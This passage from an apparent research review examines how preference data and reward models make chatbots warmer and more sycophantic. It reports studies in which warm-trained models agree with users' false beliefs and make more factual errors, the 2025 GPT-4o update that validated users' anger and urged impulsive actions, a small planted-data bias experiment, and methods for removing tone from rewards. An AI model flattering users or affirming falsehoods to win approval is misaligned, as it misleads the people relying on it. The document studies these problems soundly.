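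A win rate above 50% doesn't guarantee a higher average reward. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the average reward favours correction. Similarly, warm answers could win slightly more than half of comparisons but have a lower average reward because people strongly disliked a few gushing ones.

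Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the mistaken belief. They have not tested this.

Real reward models sometimes favour answers that agree with the user. One experiment measured how often this happens, using factual questions in which the user suggested an answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and openly available reward models scored them. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of n answers, increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

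However, the two groups of answers came from different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues accept that some of the gap may reflect a preference for an "encouraging" style. Part of the apparent reward for agreement could therefore be a reward for tone.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers when the user's belief is false. The penalty is just large enough to stop agreement becoming more common than it was in the starting policy:

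penalty = β × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of the others)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. The corrected policy is the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that meet this condition. In the warmth example, the penalty is 0.20 points, which exactly cancels the bonus. The paper doesn't test the correction, which would require a reliable way to detect agreement during training. The correction also leaves in place any agreement the starting policy already showed.

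### A bias from a few hundred pairs

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traces a small bias from the preference data to the finished policy. The paper studies formatting rather than tone, but both are easy to add to an answer without improving it.

In one experiment, researchers removed every answer containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset. They then added a few pairs that showed the same answer with and without the formatting, and labelled the formatted version as preferred. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model scored the bold version higher in 88% of test pairs, up from 57.5%. For lists, the figure rose from 51% to 77.5%. Even 0.14% of biased data raised it to 71.5%.

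A small amount of data can have a large effect because only pairs that differ in a feature provide evidence about its value. The team had removed all other evidence about bold text and lists, and the choices in the added pairs all agreed. Ordinary datasets contain many pairs that differ in warmth, often with conflicting choices, so a few hundred extra pairs would probably matter less.

Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model with both biases to train a policy that rarely used bold text. They compared one and three rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO) with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

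| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |

In the three-round version, the policy wrote new answers for the reward model to score in each round. The team also reset the penalty's starting point each round, so the penalty excluded any distance the policy had moved in earlier rounds. Under the idealised formula, three such rounds at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a warm answer by 7.4 three times, raising the share of warm answers from 30% to over 99%.

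Some of this growth can occur without planted data. Another team trained the same starting model with a reward model fitted to a larger collection of preference data, and the resulting policy used bold text in 41.5% of answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two features closer to tone. GPT-4 Turbo usually favoured answers with exclamation marks (80.5%) and answers with an affirmative opening such as "Sure" (88.75%). The reward models differed, and one chose the version with exclamation marks only 28.5% of the time. Optimising against that model would tend to produce answers with fewer exclamation marks.

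### Why training can also remove emotion

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, report a result that seems to contradict the whole idea of growing warmth. They trained Llama and Mistral models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and used automatic classifiers to score the summaries' sentiment. Their headline finding is that training on preferences reduced the variance of these scores, a measure of how widely they spread, by 30–40%. The detailed results range more widely:

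| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

Krasitskii and colleagues mainly blame the KL penalty, which they think discourages emotional words because these are less common. Weakening the penalty on emotional words by 30% raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.158, which supports this explanation. But the penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to the starting model, which had the most varied sentiment. A stronger penalty should therefore preserve more emotion, and the table shows the opposite for both algorithms. The results have no margins of error, so the loss of emotion may be real, but its cause is unclear.

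Variance can fall because the summaries became more neutral or because almost all of them became warm. For example, if we score warm answers as 1 and plain ones as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of warm answers, so it falls from 0.21 when 30% are warm to 0.04 when 96% are. Here, three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries found the trained model's more neutral, so growing warmth probably doesn't explain the fall.

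The simplest way to reconcile the two outcomes is that b can be negative. People who want a summary may prefer a restrained one, just as PRISM annotators preferred neutral wording on contentious subjects. With b = −0.20 and β = 0.1, the formula that gave a rise in the share of warm answers from 30% to 76% would instead give a fall from 30% to about 5%.

The emotion in a summary also comes mostly from the original text, whereas the warmth in a chatbot's advice is directed at the user. A reward model could favour kind words to the user and still penalise an angry phrase carried over from a Reddit post. *SENTINEL* found that negative texts were especially likely to become neutral when language models processed them repeatedly. That study didn't isolate the effect of preference training, but it shows that positive and negative emotion can fade by different amounts. A chatbot could become warmer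 in conversation while its summaries of other people's complaints became flatter.

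## What happens to models trained to sound warm or to be liked?

The formula r = a·s + b·v treats substance and warmth as separate, so a model could become warmer while staying just as accurate. In a real model the two may be connected. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* by training five models to write more warmly and then counting their mistakes.

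### The Oxford experiment

The team at the Oxford Internet Institute sampled 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share. The sample was spread evenly over six kinds of request, such as factual questions, advice and creative writing. GPT-4o then rewrote the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation. The researchers told it to keep the meaning and the facts exactly the same, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals to check.

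The researchers trained Llama 8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o to imitate the warm replies. To measure warmth, they used GPT-2, a much older language model, to calculate whether a text was more likely to follow phrases such as "My friend said" or phrases such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes.

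The test questions covered medicine, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and trivia. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. In an example from *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), the models were asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model said yes and called the evidence overwhelming, while the warm one replied that there were "lots of differing opinions".

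The team also repeated the questions and added a personal remark, a false belief (such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France), or both.

| What the user added | Extra errors in the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
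| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the error gap between warm and original models by 60%, while anger and happiness made no clear difference. False beliefs increased errors in both, but more so in the warm models. In the analysis that produced the 12.1-point gap, the gap was 6.8 points when users expressed neither a belief nor an emotion. So a little under half of the 12.1 points came from the warm models' greater sensitivity to what users had said, and the rest came from errors they would have made anyway.

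The paper's summary gives a larger range, of 10 to 30 percentage points. The figures in the table are averages over all the models and tests, so the higher numbers probably come from particular models on particular kinds of question. The university's press release turned the range into "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which describes an increase relative to the original error rates. Measured that way, the average increase was about 60%.

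### Was warmth to blame?

Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than tone had caused the extra mistakes. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school maths, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter (734 characters on average, down from 877), but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

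The most informative check was to train three of the models, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and condition, so training on these conversations did little harm when the replies were cold.

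This comparison has two weaknesses. The team had to train the cold GPT-4o with a lower learning rate than the warm one, so the training may have changed it less. Cold replies may also differ from warm ones in more than warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. For example, practice at answering directly could make a model more willing to say a claim is false.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a control that the Oxford team had left out. They rebuilt the ShareGPT data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three small models on either the warm rewrites or the original replies. These are the average scores across the three models:

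| Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medicine | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| Honesty under pressure | 50% | 46% | 55% |

Training on the original replies harmed the models as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift: the training data differed too much from the test questions. ShareGPT consists of long, rambling chats, while most of the tests consist of single factual questions. The honesty scores are harder to interpret, because Qwen's score doubled while the other two models' scores fell.

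The result weakens the case against warmth for small models, but it doesn't overturn the Oxford findings. All three of Shi and colleagues' models had about 8 billion weights. The Oxford team's cold-trained models were much larger, and its own Llama 8B was the one that lost general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions for medicine and misconceptions, whereas the Oxford models wrote their answers freely. A model that writes vaguely about "differing opinions" might still pick the right option from a list.

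The new experiment also provides little evidence about false beliefs. On its sycophancy test, the three models resisted the user's view only 4–6% of the time before any training, so warmth could not have lowered that rate much.

Some of Shi and colleagues' other results support the idea that warmth can reduce accuracy. When they gave GPT-4o mini the Oxford team's instructions to be warm, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. They didn't train the model further, so forgetting caused by distribution shift in training can't explain the drop. The prompt that gave the best trivia score asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones. But prompts had mixed effects elsewhere. The warm instructions raised Llama 8B's maths score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed prompt encouraged it to work through the problems.

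The team also trained the three models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions more closely. This mostly removed the damage to factual accuracy, even when every reply was warm. However, the warm training lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of honesty under pressure, which checks whether a model contradicts what it otherwise states to be true. Models trained with a tone matched to the task, such as firm replies to users seeking agreement, scored 7 to 29 points higher on this test than models trained to be uniformly warm. Some of that advantage may come from practice at disagreeing rather than from the tone.

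Together, the experiments suggest that training a model to be warm all the time can make it less reliable, but that some of the measured harm comes from the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues have become more cautious. Their 2025 version was titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, while the *Nature* title uses "can reduce". In the PsyPost article *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, Ibrahim said, "I don't think the takeaway is 'warmth is bad'".

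### What this says about preference data

The Oxford experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, so nobody compared pairs of answers and there was no reward model. It shows what can happen once a model becomes warmer, but it doesn't show that people's choices between answers make models warmer.

Preference data may still have contributed, because all five models were already trained assistants when the experiment began. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that annotators may have rewarded warmth over correctness during that earlier training, which led the models to link a warm style with going along with the user. The models may instead have learned this link from ordinary human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind. Repeating the experiment on models that had only been pretrained would help separate these explanations.

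If the link exists, a reward for warmth could do harm even when the reward model never prefers a wrong answer to a right one. In the earlier example, a small bonus raised the share of warm answers from 30% to 76%. If a model's warm answers were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often than its plain ones, that extra warmth would add 0.46 × 7.4, or about 3.4 points, to its error rate.

Reinforcement learning could also reduce this harm, since the reward usually favours correctness as well as warmth, whereas training a model to imitate warm answers does nothing to offset the harm. The Oxford figures may therefore overestimate the harm when a developer trains on a reward that includes both.

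In a small test, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with a reward for empathetic answers that also included terms for length and quality. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse and it resisted sycophancy slightly less often. This test is closer to how a preference for warmth would affect a chatbot, but it was a single run on one model. The researchers also rewarded empathy deliberately, whereas ordinary preference training would reward warmth by accident.

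### Agreeable characters

Companion apps often make a chatbot more likeable by giving it a character to play. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, examined whether more agreeable characters are also more sycophantic. They wrote descriptions of 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small open models play each one. The models also filled in a personality questionnaire for each character, measuring its trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy.

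Each character then responded to 4,950 messages in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. The correlation in those nine ranged from 0.22 to 0.87 and was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, the correlation was negative (−0.48).

Playing a character usually made a model less sycophantic than it was as a plain assistant. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with users 36% of the time as an assistant but only 5% of the time, on average, in character. Agreeable characters were more sycophantic than disagreeable ones, but most were still less sycophantic than the plain assistant. Shah and colleagues suggest that a detailed character description gives the model something to base its behaviour on.

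The study provides little evidence about warm wording by itself. The questionnaire's cooperation scale measures how much a character prefers to avoid conflict, so we would expect characters who score highly on it to disagree less. The users' messages were also mostly matters of opinion, where agreeing isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers detected agreement by matching keywords, which could miss a polite disagreement.

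### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a chatbot becoming too eager to please is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

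In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the GPT‑4o update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

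A simple calculation shows how adding a signal could have this effect. Suppose the main signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.5. If the thumbs signal makes up a fraction w of the total reward, then

bonus for flattery = −0.3(1 − w) + 0.5w = −0.3 + 0.8w

The bonus is negative when w is below 0.375 and positive above it. With the earlier penalty strength of β = 0.1, a weight of 0.30 would multiply the odds of a flattering answer by about 0.55, while a weight of 0.45 would multiply them by about 1.8. A modest change in w can therefore make training encourage flattery instead of discouraging it. These numbers are made up, and OpenAI has not published the real ones.

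Each thumbs rating also judges a single reply instead of comparing two, a weakness it shares with the "love" reactions on Meta's chatbot. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, as writing that "including thumbs up data at all is risky".

But the thumbs signal may not have been the main cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and reported no results from removing one change at a time. In its first explanation, it also described thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so it is unclear how much of the thumbs signal was new.

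As well as being cheerful, the model was, according to OpenAI, "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". A test for positive wording alone would have missed much of this. The model seems to have supported whatever the user was already feeling, which is more consistent with the evidence that people approve of answers that take their side than with a general taste for pleasant language.

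OpenAI's checks before the release didn't catch the model's sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model. If similar reactions had helped make the model sycophantic, the user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem.

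### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, a different, experimental version was competing for votes on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues collected the experimental version's answers, published by Arena, and had the public version answer the same prompts. They then compared the two sets of answers using the same AI judge and measure of strength they had used to analyse people's choices.

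| Trait | Strength in the Arena version compared with the public one |
|---|---|
| Longer | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

The highest possible strength is 1, so these differences are close to the maximum. A strength of 0.95 for enthusiasm means the judge saw a difference in at least 95% of the pairs and found the Arena version more enthusiastic in at least 97.5% of those.

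Arena voters had a much milder preference, choosing the more enthusiastic answer about 59% of the time. But if a developer trained a model on a reward that matched this preference, full optimisation at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of an enthusiastic answer by about 38, and the model would be enthusiastic nearly all the time.

The comparison shows that the Arena version, which people were voting for, had a very different manner from the version they could download. It doesn't prove that Meta trained the model that way, because a system prompt asking for lively answers could have produced some of the same traits. We also can't tell from it how many votes came from the enthusiasm, because the Arena version's answers were also longer and more heavily formatted.

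### How developers have handled warmth since

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat a model's personality as a possible reason to block its release. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between several personalities. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a document that records both the rollback and a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy. A reward can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, provided that the developer can measure it.

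ChatGPT has had settings for how it talks to users since December 2025, according to *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026). If users can choose a tone, developers don't have to find one that suits everybody. But if warmth and accuracy are connected, users who pick a friendlier tone might unknowingly get less reliable answers, so developers would need to test the accuracy of each setting.

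In October 2026, PCWPlus's *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. Some users still aren't convinced that the flattery has gone away. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist tried five ways of provoking it and came to a different conclusion, though five informal tests can't settle the matter.

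Users also complain when a chatbot becomes too impersonal. By December 2026, some had noticed that ChatGPT no longer addressed them by name unless they asked it to. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told an earlier model to use names less often, admitted that it had overcorrected, and began releasing a fix. Using someone's name changes the tone of an answer but not the advice in it. The complaints therefore suggest that at least some people want this kind of warmth for its own sake, and removing it does not make the answers more accurate.

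People can find a model unpleasant for reasons other than a lack of warmth. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". But the main criticism in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, was that the model often failed to understand what users wanted it to do. Adding friendly language in response to low ratings of this kind would not fix that problem.

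In September 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tested how well eight widely used models balanced honesty and sympathy. An AI system played a user who sent five messages and kept pressing for a particular answer, for instance by citing personal experience or distress. With no special instructions, the models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of conversations. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and, when choosing between two versions of a scenario, preferred one that another model had failed.

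Telling the models to put accuracy first made them less sycophantic but also colder, and they more often ignored what users had said about their feelings. Asking for both accuracy and sympathy avoided most of these side effects. So at least some of the trade-off comes from what developers ask for, and a model that has learned to please people can still deliver unwelcome news kindly when instructed to.

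## Can tone be separated from substance in the data or the reward model?

A chatbot can be both accurate and sympathetic when instructed to be. Training it to be both by default is harder, because the reward has to reflect the quality of the advice but not its tone. Researchers have tried to remove tone from the reward at several stages, starting with the analysis of people's choices.

### Adjusting for tone in the analysis

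The sentiment control that Chen and colleagues proposed for Chatbot Arena needs no new data. It adds tone to the regression that ranks the models, so each model's score estimates how it would do if every answer had the same tone. When the regression controlled for tone, emojis, length and formatting together, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose.

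Whether a model should fall when scores are adjusted for tone depends on why its warm answers won. In the earlier example of annotators who ignored tone, a right answer was worth 0.85 points, and warm answers scored about 0.20 points higher only because they were right 75% of the time and plain ones 50%. Suppose two chatbots follow this pattern, but one writes warmly in 80% of its answers and the other in 20%. The warmer chatbot is right 70% of the time and the plainer one 55%, so the warmer one should lead by about 0.13 points (0.85 × 0.15). The adjustment deducts 0.12 points (0.20 × 0.6) for its extra warmth, which leaves the two almost level. Because the voters ignored tone, the correction has removed a real advantage in accuracy.

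Adding accuracy to the regression would prevent this, provided that someone other than the voters had checked the facts.

A developer can make the same kind of adjustment to a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues write the general form as

corrected reward = r − g·v

where v is the amount of the unwanted feature and g is its coefficient in a regression of the model's scores on all the measured features. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared two corrections of this type for length. One simply deducts 0.001 points per character, so a sympathetic sentence of 100 characters costs 0.1 points. With this penalty, a reward model called FsfairX became more accurate when the better answer was the shorter one (from 77.9% to 85.1%) and slightly less accurate when it was the longer one (from 95.1% to 93.5%).

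The other correction estimates a flexible curve relating length to reward and subtracts it. On a benchmark that varies the answers' style, it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% when the wrong answer had the more attractive style, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% when the right answer did. Overall accuracy stayed at about 71%, so the correction had mostly reversed the model's bias toward attractive style.

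### Can a rewrite change only the tone?

Correcting the training data usually requires pairs of answers that differ in tone but not in substance. Pairs that differ in only one feature are hard to make even for simpler features such as length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that it is difficult to shorten an answer from length 100 to length 50 without changing anything else.

Changing an answer's tone can add or strengthen claims, even when the original facts stay in place. The warm answer about leftover rice keeps all the advice from the plain one, but it also tells users that their family is lucky to have them, which is a new claim. Published rewrites have similar problems. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the original answer said that research had shown exercise to have multiple health benefits. The sycophantic version expresses wonder at how "perfectly" exercise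 aligns with optimal health, which is a stronger claim.

Reber and colleagues designed their double rewriting to cancel out accidental changes, and they tested it on an effect that should be zero. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much beginning with a vowel changed the reward. Comparing the originals with single rewrites made an opening vowel appear to lower the reward, because the rewriter had also corrected the typos. Comparing single rewrites with double rewrites gave an effect close to zero. When they applied the method to real reward models, they found that simple averages had overstated the effects of length and complexity and understated the effect of sentiment.

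*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) tries to prevent accidental changes instead of cancelling them. A language model first quotes the exact words that show a feature, and the editor then changes as little as possible beyond those words. Two AI judges rated how well edits that removed a feature left everything else alone. The edits scored 9.3 and 9.2 out of 10 when made with the quoted words, and 8.0 and 8.4 without them.

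Highly rated edits can still change too much. In one example, a response to the question "Why are waves always on land?" ended by asking whether there are water waves on the moon. The editor was supposed to add a request for clarification. It asked which type of wave the user meant, but it also removed the moon question. The reward rose by 2.5 points, and some of that may have come from removing the irrelevant question.

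A careful rewrite of factual advice can probably change the tone while leaving the substance nearly intact. Separating the two is much harder when the user asks for a judgement. If someone asks, "Was I wrong to shout at my son?", the reply "That's so understandable" comforts them and partly answers the question. A plain version would have to drop some of that answer or state it outright.

### Training on rewritten pairs

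Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewrites to retrain reward models, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs from the Skywork preference dataset in which neither answer showed a particular feature, such as jargon or sycophancy. GPT-4o added the feature to the rejected answer, and the original chosen answer remained preferred. The team mixed these pairs with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena and trained the reward models further.

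Across five features, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people chose the answer with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general benchmark barely changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1.

Disagreement between the models and people rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, the only feature close to tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the models had already chosen the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did. The rise may also be noise, since the people judging these pairs agreed with each other no more than chance would predict.

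Overcorrection is a built-in risk of this method. The feature is always in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to penalise it rather than ignore it. Moya and colleagues instead use ties, which are pairs with the same substance but different spurious features, and pick the winner at random. If the reward model scores the two answers m points apart, the average training penalty for a tie is

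−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

This loss is smallest when m = 0, so training on a tie pushes the model to score both responses equally. The strength of the push is ½ tanh(m/2), where tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. A tie has no effect if the model already scores its two responses equally, while a gap of 2 points produces almost four times the push of a gap of 0.41. Moya and colleagues therefore recommend scoring candidate ties first and training on those with the largest gaps. In their experiments, this reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties.

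The rice example shows how differently the two methods behave. Suppose again that annotators prefer the warm answer to the plain one 60% of the time and check facts carelessly, so that warmth is worth 0.41 points and correctness only 0.20. The warm but wrong answer then beats the plain, correct one. A developer could add ties between the warm and plain versions of the correct answer, with the plain one lengthened to match. Alternatively, the developer could add counterfactual pairs in which the plain, correct answer always beats the warm but wrong one. If correctness stays at 0.20 points, the value of warmth changes like this:

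| Added pairs for each ordinary warm-versus-plain comparison | Warmth after adding ties | Warmth after adding counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.41 | +0.41 |
| 0.5 | +0.27 | −0.34 |
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.75 |
| 3 | +0.10 | −1.59 |

With one tie per comparison, the dangerous answer and the plain, correct one score the same, and more ties put the correct one ahead. Counterfactual pairs work faster but are easy to overdo. With about two pairs for every nine comparisons, warmth would have no effect on the score. With one for every two, a warm, correct answer scores −0.14 and a plain, wrong one scores 0, so the model ranks the wrong answer higher. The developer could avoid this by adding an equal number of pairs in which a warm, correct answer beats a plain, wrong one.

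He and colleagues also put the unwanted feature in the rejected answer, but they first use an explainer model to find features that a reward model favours. The explainer proposes features that might explain why one answer scored higher than another. The researchers test each feature by adding it to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one, and they count it as confirmed only if the score moves as predicted both times. Even after training, only 38–48% of the explainer's proposals passed both tests.

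One general pattern they identified in RM-Mistral-7B was a preference for "friendly, validating, or engaged conversational framing". This is one of the more direct signs of a reward model favouring warmth, but it wasn't among the six features they then tried to remove. The closest of the six was restating the user's situation or feelings to seem thorough and empathetic.

Their corrective training raised overall accuracy on a test of resistance to superficial tricks from 70.2% to 78.7% for RM-Mistral-7B. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the rewriting. The test's sycophancy questions gave a different result:

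| Reward model | Before | After more ordinary data | After targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 68.6% | 66.2% | 72.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 77.6% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | 79.5% | 76.2% | 77.1% |

Adding more ordinary data made all three models worse at resisting sycophancy. The targeted pairs prevented this decline in FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B but did little to prevent it in the Skywork model. They clearly improved only FsfairX.

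Tests that add a superficial feature to an answer can be misleading if they count only the reward model's new mistakes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) counts both new mistakes and new correct judgments. Adding biases made one Skywork model switch from right to wrong on 499 pairs and from wrong to right on 230. For a newer version, the figures were 288 and 243. Most of the newer model's changes cancel out, so counting only its new mistakes would make it look far more biased than it is.

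### Changing the labels

A developer can also change which answer counts as preferred without editing the answers. Movva and colleagues used this method to counter the Arena voters' dislike of refusals. They found the pairs in which their refusal feature was strongest, where one answer typically refused a harmful request and the other complied, and swapped the winner and loser. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer in 8.9% of safety tests. After 1,000 swaps, this rose to 46.2%, and performance on other skills, such as maths, did not clearly change.

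The swapped labels also changed Arena's ranking of chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

Movva and colleagues didn't try this with tone, where it would be harder to justify. In the refusal pairs, they could argue that the voters had chosen the wrong answer. But when a voter chooses between the warm answer about rice and an equally accurate plain one, neither choice is a mistake. Swapping the label would record a preference for coldness that nobody expressed, while turning the pair into a tie would record only that tone shouldn't decide the choice.

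Even a tie may misrepresent people whose tastes differ. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of annotators in the Community Alignment dataset preferred paragraphs to lists, unlike the majority. Letting the model learn each person's preference on this one feature slightly improved its predictions. A developer could also let the model learn each person's preference for warmth, while keeping the reward for accuracy the same for everyone.

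### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Other methods leave the data unchanged and edit what the reward model computes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, start with pairs of inputs that differ in one feature. For uncertainty, one version says "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other gives the same answer directly. As a reward model reads each version, it produces a long list of numbers, h, just before it calculates the score. The researchers average these lists for each version, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents the feature. They then remove that direction from every new answer:

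h_new = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how strongly the answer shows the feature, and α sets how much of it to remove, with 1 meaning all of it. In a typical reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w. The correction therefore lowers the score by α(p·h)(w·p), where w·p is how much the score rises per unit of the feature. This resembles the regression correction, except that it measures the feature using the model's internal numbers.

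The method worked fairly well for length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. When the researchers removed all three biases, the average accuracy of five reward models on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In another test, the models picked the answer they scored highest out of 64 for each maths problem. The method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct picks rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

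Some of the newer reward models were biased towards short answers, the opposite of the length bias people usually worry about. Their developers had chosen training data to stop them favouring long answers, and the models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. The same correction reduced this bias too.

Fein and colleagues tested reward models for sycophancy by choosing questions that each model could answer correctly and adding a user's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as weakening the models' support for users who were right. The models seem to represent agreeing with a user in much the same way whether or not the user is correct.

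The team didn't test warmth. Like "I'm not entirely sure", a sympathetic opening is a recognisable phrase that could precede almost any answer, so it might be easy to remove. But in preference data, warm wording often comes with agreement, so a direction calculated from ordinary warm and plain answers would probably mix the two. It would be safer to calculate it from matched rewrites, half of them agreeing with the user and half disagreeing.

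Removing a feature completely can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues checked whether reward models preferred statements of high confidence when an answer was right and low confidence when it was wrong. In one Skywork model, removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged. Removing warmth completely might also discard useful information, because a model that ignored it couldn't distinguish a decent reply to a bereaved user from a callous one.

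### Switching off neurons and features

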